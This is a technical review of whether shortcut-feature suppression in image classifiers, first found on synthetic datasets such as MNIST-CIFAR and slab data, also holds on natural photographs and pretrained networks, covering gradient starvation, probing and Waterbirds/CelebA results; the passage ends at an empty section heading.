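# Do findings on feature suppression in synthetic data hold for natural data and pretrained models?

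## Shortcut cues, suppression and the datasets used to study them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, until its labels match the ones people gave to a large set of example pictures. There is usually more than one way to get these labels right. For example, most of the butterfly pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also show flowers (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). A network could score well on butterflies by detecting flowers. A cue is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data; most papers call it a feature.

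Experiments on artificial images have found that a network trained on two cues, one simple and one complex, often learns to use only the simple one. It is less clear whether the same happens with ordinary photographs or with large pretrained networks. The answer matters for image recognition and for arguments about goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent faced with new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

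### One picture, two cues

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset of 60,000 images that each place a handwritten digit from MNIST above a colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Each image is 64 pixels tall and 32 wide. Images in one class pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair a one with a truck. A network could learn to separate the classes by the digits, the photographs or both, so the dataset can be used to test which it relies on.

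Four standard network designs, trained on images that were half digit and half photograph, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Their output did not depend on the photograph at all. One of the four reached 95.4% when trained on the photograph half alone, so the digit is a slightly more accurate cue. It is also much more available, meaning that a network can extract it from the raw pixels more easily.

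Suppose now that the intended task was to recognise vehicles. The vehicle is then the core cue, which defines the task, and the digit is a shortcut cue, which predicts the label in training but may not do so later. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) defines a cue as core if the distribution of the label, given the cue, is the same in the training and test environments. Otherwise the cue is "spurious", the usual word in the papers for a shortcut. The definition has to refer to the test environment because nothing in MNIST-CIFAR's training pictures identifies the vehicle as the core cue. Judged on those pictures alone, a network that relies on digits has made no error.

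A counterexample, which is a training picture in which the two cues disagree, could show which cue is the shortcut. One example is a zero above a truck, labelled "truck". The correlation strength is the share of training pictures in which the shortcut cue agrees with the label. It is 100% in the original MNIST-CIFAR and would be 95% if five in every hundred pictures were counterexamples.

Counterexamples pull only weakly on a network under standard training, which minimises the average loss over the training set. (The papers call it empirical risk minimization, or ERM.) With $n$ training pictures $x_i$, labels $y_i$, weights $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the prediction gets worse, standard training looks for

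$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

At 95% correlation, a rule that looks only at the digit already gets 95% of the terms in that sum right.

Average accuracy hides this problem when the test pictures have the same mix as the training pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut cue, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. MNIST-CIFAR has four groups: car with zero, car with one, truck with zero, and truck with one. A network that uses only the digit gets every picture right in two groups and wrong in the other two, so on a test set with equal-sized groups its average accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Papers differ in which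 of these numbers they report, so readers can easily mistake the same result for different findings.

Training can start from random weights or from the weights of a network that has already learned a broad task, such as classifying ImageNet photographs. The earlier training is called pretraining, and the further training on the task at hand is called fine-tuning. The choice of starting weights could matter a lot for the zero-and-car picture, because ImageNet's categories include cars and trucks but not handwritten digits.

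### Not used, or not represented

Suppression is the loss of one predictive cue because another is present. In its milder form, the network does not use the suppressed cue for its output, though its internal activations may still encode it. In its more severe form, the network does not represent the cue at all. If the activations still encode the cue, refitting the network's final layer on a small balanced set of images may be enough to make the network use it. Otherwise, the rest of the network has to change too.

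To test whether a network uses a cue, an experimenter changes the cue at test time and watches the output. Shah and colleagues do this with MNIST-CIFAR, in which each picture combines a digit and a photograph. They first keep each test picture's photograph and label but replace its digit with one from another picture drawn at random. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depends on the digit. They then keep the digit and randomise the photograph. If accuracy and the raw scores behind the labels stay essentially the same, the network does not use the photograph. Both tests are necessary because a network that needed both halves would also lose accuracy when the digit changed. In their results, random digits scrambled the networks' scores, while random photographs left them essentially unchanged.

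Kirichenko and colleagues use a variant, the core-only test, that removes the shortcut cue by replacing the digit in the top half of the image with a black rectangle. They note that the network's output may still depend on the top half. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat the black rectangle as a faint 1.

Experimenters test whether a network represents a feature by training a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal activations. They freeze the network, run pictures through it, record the activations in a late layer, and fit a linear classifier to predict "car" or "truck" from them. The pictures used for fitting must have balanced groups. Otherwise the probe could succeed by using the digit, and its accuracy would not show whether the network represents the vehicle.

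A probe's score on a trained network should also be compared with its score on an untrained one, because chance is too low a baseline. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) examine separately which cues a network uses and which it represents. They found that a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of a randomly initialised AlexNet, so they count a cue as suppressed only when it is less readable after training than before. Shape still met this stricter standard when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. Training made shape harder to read from two of AlexNet's layers, while colour remained almost perfectly readable.

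As another baseline, Kirichenko and colleagues train a network on digits alone, then fit a probe to classify the bottom halves of images, which the network never saw in training. The probe reaches 92.1% accuracy when the bottom half shows a coat or a dress, but only 61.4% when it shows a car or a truck. A probe accuracy of 90% on coats and dresses would therefore not be evidence that the network had learned anything about clothes during training.

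The two kinds of test can give opposite results on the same network. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) applies them to networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR at 95% correlation. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of adjusting weights in small steps, worst-group accuracy was 0.81% on ordinary test pictures and 1.66% with the digit half blacked out, but a probe on the same networks reached 71.04%. The tests of use suggest almost total suppression, while the probe suggests that the networks kept a good deal of information about the vehicle. The probe's score is perhaps ten points higher than training on digits alone would give, though this estimate relies on Kirichenko and colleagues' baseline, which comes from a differently trained network. The 1.66% is about what we would expect from a network that ignores the photograph, since one that gave every blacked-out picture the same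 label would score 100% on one class and 0% on the other.

The same experiment with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, gave 14.17%, 20.63% and 84.66%. The pictures and the correlation strength were the same, so the change in training method shifted all three measurements.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different method to distinguish the features a network uses from those it represents. It keeps only the top-ranked components of networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR and finds that the reduced networks do respond to the photograph. This suggests that training had left some trace of the vehicle in the original networks.

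### How researchers build the datasets

MNIST-CIFAR now belongs to a family of datasets called Dominoes, named after their stacked halves. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) built one version with CIFAR-10 cars and trucks in the bottom half and another with coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In both training sets, the digit in the top half correlates perfectly with the label. At test time, the digit is random and the label follows the bottom half. Models trained in the standard way scored 50.0% on the vehicles and 52.9% on the clothes, close to guessing.

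Kirichenko and colleagues added a third version, with a seven or a nine in the bottom half, and made all three versions at correlation strengths of 95%, 99% and 100%. The top half always shows a zero or a one. The datasets therefore differ in how difficult the core cue is and in how many counterexamples they contain, and the experimenter knows exactly where each cue is in the image.

Waterbirds is less simple but uses real photographs. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds along their outlines from a standard collection of bird photographs and pasted each one onto a photographed background. The bird is the core cue and the background is the shortcut. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training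 set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour, blond or not, as the label and gender as the shortcut cue. Any correlation between the two comes from the photographs themselves, since nothing is pasted into them.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Does the shortcut cue agree with the label? |
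|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | Yes |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | No |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | No |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Yes |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | No |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | Yes |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | Yes |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | No |

Papers list the Waterbirds groups in different orders, which has led to at least one error. The main text of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper gives the same four sizes but lists waterbirds on water first, which would make landbirds on water the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land. Given that, the 95% rule determines which size belongs to each of the other three groups.

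The validation and test sets of Waterbirds place each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. When Sagawa and colleagues report an average, however, they weight the groups by their share of the training set. A network fine-tuned from pretrained weights could score 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group because that group, waterbirds on land, makes up about 1% of the average. The network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

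Researchers again choose which cue counts as the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 73.8% for the usual task. Either cue seems able to interfere with the other, and it is not obvious which one should be called "simple".

A single figure for correlation strength describes Dominoes and Waterbirds completely but badly understates the problem in CelebA. By the definition above, CelebA's correlation strength is only about 55%, because more of the women have non-blond hair than blond hair. The shortcut works only for men, about 2% of whom are blond, so "man, therefore not blond" is a very good rule. Standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

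### Three differences that arrive together

A synthetic study and a natural one usually differ in how natural the cues are, how strong the correlation is, and whether the network was pretrained. Results therefore can't be read as a simple trend from artificial to natural datasets. Waterbirds, which puts real photographs into artificial scenes, would fall in the middle of that range, and Spawrious, a later benchmark of computer-generated dog pictures, would fall somewhere near it. But the strength of the correlation also varies, since MNIST-CIFAR in its original form has no counterexamples and Waterbirds has 240. Pretraining can differ even within one paper. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their Dominoes networks from random weights and their main Waterbirds networks from ImageNet weights. If the core cue fares better on Waterbirds, the comparison can't show which of the three differences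 was responsible.

A difference in counterexamples, images or pretraining might be enough on its own to change the result. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the counterexamples from Waterbirds but still used photographs and a pretrained model, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.8% to 38.4%. In a separate experiment, they kept the counterexamples but removed the pretraining, and worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 6.9%.

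The size of Waterbirds may confound that last comparison. It has 4,795 training images, about a tenth as many as MNIST-CIFAR, which may be too few for a network starting from random weights to learn to recognize birds. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, removing pretraining lowered the result by only seven points, from 46.9% to 39.8%. The effect of pretraining varies by dataset, so one cannot subtract a fixed amount from a Waterbirds result to make it comparable with a Dominoes result.

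Ye and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on synthetic Dominoes images, an unusual combination in this literature. Their experiments also showed that datasets differ in how noisy each cue is, meaning roughly how often it fails to match the label. For the shortcut cue, noise is another measure of correlation strength, and they put it at 5% in Waterbirds. The core cue can also be noisy, for instance when people mislabel photographs. Standard training improved what a refitted final layer could achieve when the core cue was less noisy than the shortcut cue, and worsened it when the core cue was noisier. Waterbirds and the usual Dominoes sets are built with no noise in the core cue, a favourable condition that ordinary labelled photographs may not meet.

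## The view that simple cues shut out complex ones in general

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary network training to find simple functions. Until 2020, researchers mostly discussed it as a benefit, because it could explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. That year, Shah and colleagues argued that the same tendency does harm. They claimed that a network may use only the simplest cue that predicts the label, even when other cues are more reliable. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of which cues networks learn from noisy data, credits them as the first to focus on the harm.

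Hermann and Lampinen reached a related conclusion in the same year by probing what networks represent. A third group proposed a mechanism called gradient starvation. Together, these papers make the best case that suppression is general.

### Slabs as a measure of simplicity

A handwritten zero looks simpler than a car, but the claim that simple cues shut out complex ones is circular unless simplicity is measured independently of which cues the network ends up using. Shah and colleagues built synthetic datasets for this purpose. Each example starts as a list of numbers, one per cue and 50 by default. A random rotation then mixes the numbers, so the network has to learn to find the cues.

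The simplest cue is linear. Its value lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates them. In a slab cue, the two classes alternate along the number line. With three slabs, one class is in the middle and the other is on both sides. A cue is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. A linear cue needs one piece, a five-slab cue needs four and a seven-slab cue needs six.

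Every cue in the first experiments predicts the label perfectly. The experimenters randomised cues at test time, as they did with MNIST-CIFAR, to see which ones a trained network used. The table gives the results for networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Simple cue | Complex cues | Score with the simple cue randomised | Score with all complex cues randomised |
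|---|---|---|---|
| One linear | 49 five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One linear | 249 five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab | 49 seven-slab | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab | 249 seven-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |

249 perfect cues together had no measurable influence on the output when one simpler cue was present. Convolutional and recurrent networks behaved the same way.

The networks could learn the complex cues. When the experimenters removed the simple cue and kept the number of examples the same, networks reached 100% accuracy with the slabs. Networks also ignored a five-slab cue next to a linear cue but relied on it entirely next to seven-slab cues. Whether a network uses a cue therefore seems to depend on what else is in the data, not on a fixed limit to the complexity it can handle.

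Relying on one cue makes a network fragile. A classifier that averaged all the cues would have a much larger margin, so an attacker would have to change an input more to flip the predicted label. On MNIST-CIFAR, the networks ignored the photograph in each input, even though a classifier can reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues computed a single small perturbation that fooled a trained network on many of these images, and 99.3% of the perturbation's size was in the digit's pixels.

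### A less reliable cue can still win

If two cues are equally reliable, relying on the simpler one doesn't reduce accuracy on the training distribution. A harder test is whether a network will rely on the simpler cue even when doing so lowers its accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the linear cue noisy by giving 10% of examples a value between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of their class. A threshold classifies half of those examples correctly by chance, so the best accuracy from the linear cue is 95%. The other 49 cues were seven-slab cues, each of which predicted the class perfectly.

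They trained networks of six sizes and searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. It stayed in that range when they randomised all the slab cues, but fell to about 50% when they randomised the linear cue. The networks had relied on the least predictive cue in the dataset, which lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points.

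Training accuracy in this experiment was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear cue alone allows. The networks must have fitted most of the ambiguous training examples by memorising their incidental details. One reason a few informative examples may fail to teach a network the complex cue is that the network can get them right without learning anything that carries over to new examples.

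The result fits poorly with one newer theory. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose that networks select cues much as an efficient compressor would. A complex cue becomes worth learning once there is enough data for its better predictions to save more bits than its description takes. They found that networks followed this pattern on a partly synthetic benchmark. But the noisy slab dataset had 40,000 training examples, about 4,000 of them ambiguous, and recording the labels of the ambiguous examples takes one bit each, or about 4,000 bits. A seven-slab rule needs a direction in 50 dimensions and six thresholds, which should take several hundred bits. On this rough count, an ideal compressor would have switched to a slab cue, but the networks did not.

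### The theorem for one-hidden-layer networks

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the claim for a simplified dataset. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The first coordinate is a linear cue, with $x_1 = y$. The second is a three-slab cue: $x_2$ is $0$ when $y=-1$, and is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability when $y=+1$. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random noise. The network has $k$ hidden units:

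$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij}x_i\Big).$$

The output weights $v_j$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$, and training adjusts only the $w_{ij}$, which start small and random. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$, which is zero for any example whose margin $yf(x)$ has reached 1. Given enough dimensions and training examples, a fixed number of gradient steps leads with high probability to a network that makes almost no errors and has

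$$|w_{1j}|=\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}\Big(1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\log d}}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk\log d}}\Big),\qquad |w_{2j}|=O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk\log d}}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant. Ignoring logarithms, the weights on the linear cue are about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than those on the slab cue, which have barely moved from their starting values.

Symmetry explains most of this. Early in training, equal numbers of positive examples with $x_2=+1$ and $x_2=-1$ push a slab weight in opposite directions, so their effects cancel. Negative examples have $x_2=0$ and do not push it. In contrast, every example that activates the unit pushes the linear cue's weight, $w_{1j}$, in the same direction. By the time $w_{1j}$ has grown to about $2/\sqrt{k}$, the linear cue alone has brought every example's margin close to 1, where the hinge loss vanishes and learning stops.

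This dataset is very special, but later theorems relax its assumptions. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, allow any distribution in which the cues are independent given the label, one cue is linearly separable and at least one other could classify perfectly with a nonlinear boundary. They show that if training a very wide network with one hidden layer converges, the final network depends only on the linear cue, under some technical conditions. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, do not require a linear cue. They prove that early in training, the hidden units with appreciable weights cluster around a few directions that do not depend on the number of hidden units.

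The assumption that features are independent given the label is hard to satisfy in photographs. A bird's pose, apparent size and background tend to vary together even within one species. The theorems also cover only networks with one hidden layer, while the image classifiers in this literature have dozens.

### What the networks represented

Testing which cues a network uses doesn't show whether it still represents the cues it ignores. Hermann and Lampinen examined this with a dataset called Trifeature, in which each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They rendered 100 versions of every combination, so they had 100,000 images and could pick training sets with any correlation they wanted. They fitted their probes on images in which shape, texture and colour were independent.

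In untrained networks, probes read colour most easily, then shape, then texture. The order was the same for AlexNet and the deeper, more modern ResNet-50. Training a network to classify one property while the other two were irrelevant made that property easier to read, unless the probe's accuracy was already at its ceiling. It also made the irrelevant properties harder to read, though probes still did better than chance on them.

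In the next experiment, two properties each predicted the label perfectly. Trained networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, the same order as in untrained networks. Pairing texture with shape left texture less readable in AlexNet's last convolutional layer than before training, just as pairing shape with colour had made shape harder to read. Later papers develop the idea that networks favour the property that is easier to extract, and call this ease of extraction "availability".

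In these image experiments, the losing cue was still partly readable. The clearest case of a missing cue comes from a dataset of 32-bit strings. The first half of each string carries an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The second half carries a hard cue, the exclusive-or (XOR) of input bits, which requires a hidden layer. Hermann and Lampinen fixed the hard cue's predictivity (how often it matches the label) at 90% and varied the easy cue's from 50% to 100%.

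Networks relied on the hard cue when the easy one was barely predictive. But they already relied more on the easy cue when it was right 80% of the time and the hard cue 90%. The cues fail independently here, so the hard cue is more likely to be right when the two disagree, and the most accurate rule is to follow it every time. Networks that relied more on the easy cue were therefore less accurate than they could have been, as they were on the noisy slab data.

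Probes could read the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. More powerful nonlinear probes, fitted on 2,048 examples, did little better. A probe could still read a single input bit from the same half of the string with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept information about the input bits but had not combined it into the cue, so refitting the last layer would not have recovered the cue. The experiment was small, with five-layer networks and 256 training examples, but it is direct evidence for the severe form of suppression.

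### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. Learning the frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rare one, so the network learns the rare one more slowly. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues developed this into a general theory of networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

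For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example with margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The gradient for any weight is the weight's effect on the margin multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start of training, $m$ is about 0 and this factor is one half. Suppose the network quickly learns one cue, which alone raises the margin to 4.6. The loss on the example is then low, and the factor has fallen to about 0.01. The factor applies to every cue in the example, so a slower cue now gets a fiftieth of the training signal it had at the start.

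The formal definition uses a simplified network, so wide that its weights hardly move during training. Its outputs are then approximately linear in its weights: $\hat{y}=\Phi_0\theta$, where $\theta$ is the change in the weights since the start and $\Phi_0$ records how each output responds to each weight. Let $Y$ be the diagonal matrix of labels. The singular value decomposition

$$Y\Phi_0=USV^{T}$$

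splits the training set into features. Feature $j$ is row $j$ of $V^T$, its strength $s_j$ is the $j$-th singular value, and column $j$ of $U$ gives its weight in each example. The network's response to the features is $z=U^{T}Y\hat{y}=SV^{T}\theta$. Writing $z_j^*$ for the response at the end of training, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0.$$

The paper's printed definition has $z_i^*$ in the numerator, but its theorem shows that this should be $z_j^*$. The corrected definition describes cases where making feature $i$ stronger makes the network respond less to feature $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens with two features of unequal strength if the examples mix them slightly. If each example contained only one feature, learning one would not affect the other.

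This definition is weaker than the claim about slabs, because a starved response is smaller than it would otherwise have been but may still be far from zero. The features are also directions from a matrix decomposition, which may not correspond to concepts such as "bird" and "background". Morwani and colleagues make the related complaint that the theorem's conditions are hard to interpret.

Pezeshki and colleagues use the theory to propose a remedy called spectral decoupling. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^2$. This limits how confident the network's predictions become from a cue it has already learned, and in the simplified network it removes the coupling between features. They also tested the remedy on ordinary networks, which their proof does not cover.

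The simplest test used two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. When a narrow gap let a straight line separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this. Spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary that followed the crescents.

In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell low digits from high ones. Colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Standard training reached 23.7% on the test set and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. When shown colour without a digit, the standard and spectrally decoupled networks both scored 9.4%, so spectral decoupling had led the network to use shape as well as colour. However, the low score for standard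 training is weak evidence of a bias towards simplicity, because colour was the more accurate cue in training as well as the easier one. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts at most 75% of them.

CelebA is the only test in these three papers that sets a shortcut against a core cue in unaltered photographs. Standard training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on blond men, the worst group. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%. The gain came from a modified penalty that pulls outputs towards a different target for each class, 0.44 for the larger class and 2.5 for the smaller. The experimenters tuned these targets and the strength of each penalty to maximise worst-group accuracy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rebalancing the classes rather than from relieving starvation.

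The standard network's average accuracy also shows that it still used the core cue, hair colour. About 15% of CelebA's training images show blond people, and most of the women are not blond, so the best rule based on gender alone is to answer "not blond" every time, which would score about 85%. The network scored almost 95%, so it must have used hair colour. Its failure on blond men means that gender often outweighed hair colour for them.

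### Two cues in a linear model

A logistic regression with two weights shows what the mechanism can do by itself. For each picture, the model receives a shortcut cue $x_s$, equal to $+3$ or $-3$, and a core cue $x_c$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The core cue's sign always matches the label. The logit is $w_s x_s + w_c x_c$, and a positive logit means the positive class. Let $u=3w_s$ and $v=w_c$ be the two cues' contributions to the logit of a positive picture in which they agree. Then any picture whose cues agree has margin $u+v$, and a counterexample, where they disagree, has margin $v-u$.

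Suppose first that there are no counterexamples. Both weights start at zero and follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient for $w_s$ is three times the gradient for $w_c$, because its input is three times as large. Multiplying $w_s$ by 3 to get $u$ brings in the factor again:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{9}{1+e^{u+v}},\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{u+v}}.$$

So $u$ stays nine times as large as $v$ throughout training. When the margin reaches 4.6, the model gives the right label a probability of 99%, and $v$ is 0.46. A positive picture with a conflicting shortcut then gets a logit of $0.46-4.14=-3.68$, and the model assigns it to the wrong class with 97.5% confidence. If the shortcut had been the same size as the core cue, $v$ would have been 2.3, half the margin. The stronger shortcut thus weakens the response to the core cue, which fits the definition of starvation.

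Now let 5% of the pictures be counterexamples:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=9\left[\frac{0.95}{1+e^{u+v}}-\frac{0.05}{1+e^{v-u}}\right],\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{0.95}{1+e^{u+v}}+\frac{0.05}{1+e^{v-u}}.$$

Both terms in the second equation are positive, so $v$ never stops growing. The two terms in the first equation pull against each other. Since $u$ responds about nine times as fast as $v$, we can treat it as settled at each value of $v$ and set its derivative to zero, which gives

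$$e^{v}\left(e^{u}-19e^{-u}\right)=18.$$

At $v=0$ the solution is $u=\ln 19\approx 2.94$, the log-odds of a cue that is right 95% of the time. As $v$ grows, the bracket must shrink towards zero, so $u$ falls towards $\tfrac12\ln 19\approx 1.47$. The model gets counterexamples right once $v$ exceeds $u$. Setting $u=v$ in the equation gives $e^{2v}=37$, or $v\approx 1.81$.

Solving the two equations without assuming that $u$ has settled puts the crossing slightly later, near 1.85. Reaching it takes a little more than twice as much training as the model without counterexamples needed to reach its margin of 4.6. If an experimenter stopped training at that earlier point, the model would still misclassify every counterexample, though with a logit of about −1.1 instead of −3.68.

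In this model, even a few counterexamples are enough for the core cue to eventually outweigh the simple one. The noisy slab networks also had a simple cue that misled on 5% of examples, but their complex cues never gained any influence. The linear model leaves out at least two things that could account for the difference. The core cue is one of its inputs, so $v$ gets a gradient from the first step. A network has to construct a slab cue or the shape of a bird from its inputs, and the theorem above describes a case in which the early gradient towards doing so is close to zero. The linear model also cannot memorise examples. It has only two weights, so it can get counterexamples right only by relying more on the core cue. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network, in contrast, fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land and still failed on new ones.

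*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses linear classifiers with richer inputs, which can fit a small group of examples separately. It relates the weight on the shortcut to a "geometric skew", the gap between the size of the weights needed to separate the small group of counterexamples and the size needed to separate the whole training set. When the core cue can separate the whole set with small weights, the classifier puts little weight on the shortcut.

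The example also assumes that the core cue never fails. If it failed independently on a fraction $q$ of pictures, training would settle at $u=\ln 19$ and $v=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. When the two cues conflict, the model would then follow the core cue only if that cue failed less often than the shortcut, which fits what Ye and colleagues found about noise.

### How far the authors expected the result to extend

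Shah and colleagues said that their evidence came from constructed datasets. There they found poor robustness, unreliable confidence and lower accuracy, harms they "conjecture to hold more widely across datasets and domains". Their reason was that, as with real datasets, the constructed ones contain several cues of differing simplicity and reliability, and networks trained on them fail in familiar ways. Their everyday example was telling white swans from bears. Colour works for nearly every picture except those of polar bears, while shape is harder to learn but would work for almost all pictures.

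The argument can explain failures on real data only if shortcut cues are simple, which Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis. This is true by design in MNIST-CIFAR, but whether a lake is simpler than a duck in a photograph is an empirical question. The slab measure cannot settle it, because nobody knows how many straight pieces a boundary between ducks and other birds would need in pixel space.

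There were other gaps between the conjecture and the tests. The cues were in separate coordinates or separate halves of an image, and were independent given the label. The complex cues in the slab data were perfectly reliable. None of the image experiments used a network that had already learned from other photographs. One experiment on slab data came close to this. Some networks started from weights that already relied on seven-slab cues, and were then trained with a linear cue added. Networks that started near enough to those weights still relied on the slabs, but less than before. Networks that started closer to random weights came to rely only on the linear cue.

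Hermann and Lampinen were more cautious. They used synthetic data because nobody can control how cues relate to labels in datasets like ImageNet, and they called for work in broader settings. They advised practitioners not to assume that a network will use, or even represent, a cue just because it predicts the label. This advice follows from their results without any claim about how often suppression happens. Pezeshki and colleagues wrote that starvation is likely an important factor in networks' reliance on superficial cues, but that it does no harm when the cue the network learns still predicts the label at test time.

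*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) observes that earlier measures of simplicity bias all relied on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes a measure based on frequency instead. Morwani and colleagues had tried to avoid that reliance by testing for suppression without naming the cues. They froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a network with one hidden layer on its 2,048 output features. This network was 91.9% accurate on Waterbirds. Its accuracy was 91.5% when they kept three directions in the feature space and replaced everything else with values from another image, but fell to 62.5% when they replaced those three directions and kept the rest. A second network trained only on the remaining directions still classified well, so the first had left useful information unused.

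This result extends part of the conjecture to photographs, because the network relied on a small part of the predictive information it was given. The three directions could encode the background, the bird or a mixture of both, so the result does not show that a simple cue shut out a complex one.

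## The view that networks learn the core cue but give it too little weight

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that, on benchmarks with a shortcut, standard training usually leads a network to represent both the core cue and the shortcut. They attribute the errors to the final layer, which gives the shortcut too much weight. If they are right, the total suppression on slab data and MNIST-CIFAR is a special case, and refitting the final layer would repair most networks that rely on a shortcut.

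### Waterbirds with the background removed

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on three versions of Waterbirds. In the usual version, the background matches the label in 95% of images. They made a 100% version by deleting the 240 counterexamples, and a 50% version by swapping backgrounds until half disagreed with the label. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. They also trained a fourth network only on birds against grey.

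| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correlation | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network that relied only on the background would give nearly every image with a grey background the same label, and so would score close to 0% on one kind of bird. The 94.0% in the third row therefore means that, unlike the networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR, this network used the core cue even though it saw no counterexamples in training.

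Both results can be true of one network if the contributions of the two cues add up in its score. On Waterbirds, the score for an ordinary image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-cue linear model also adds its cues' contributions, with a margin of $v-u$ on counterexamples. Removing the background removes the shortcut's contribution $u$, so any positive contribution $v$ from the bird gives the right label. The grey test is therefore lenient, because it shows that the bird moves the score toward the right label for about 94% of images but not by how much.

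The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it had no chance to associate water with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as that of the 95% network. Unfamiliar scenery can lower accuracy as much as a learned shortcut can, so a low score on ordinary images does not by itself identify the cause.

The pattern also holds when the task is to classify the background and the bird is the shortcut. With no counterexamples, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

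### The Dominoes sweep

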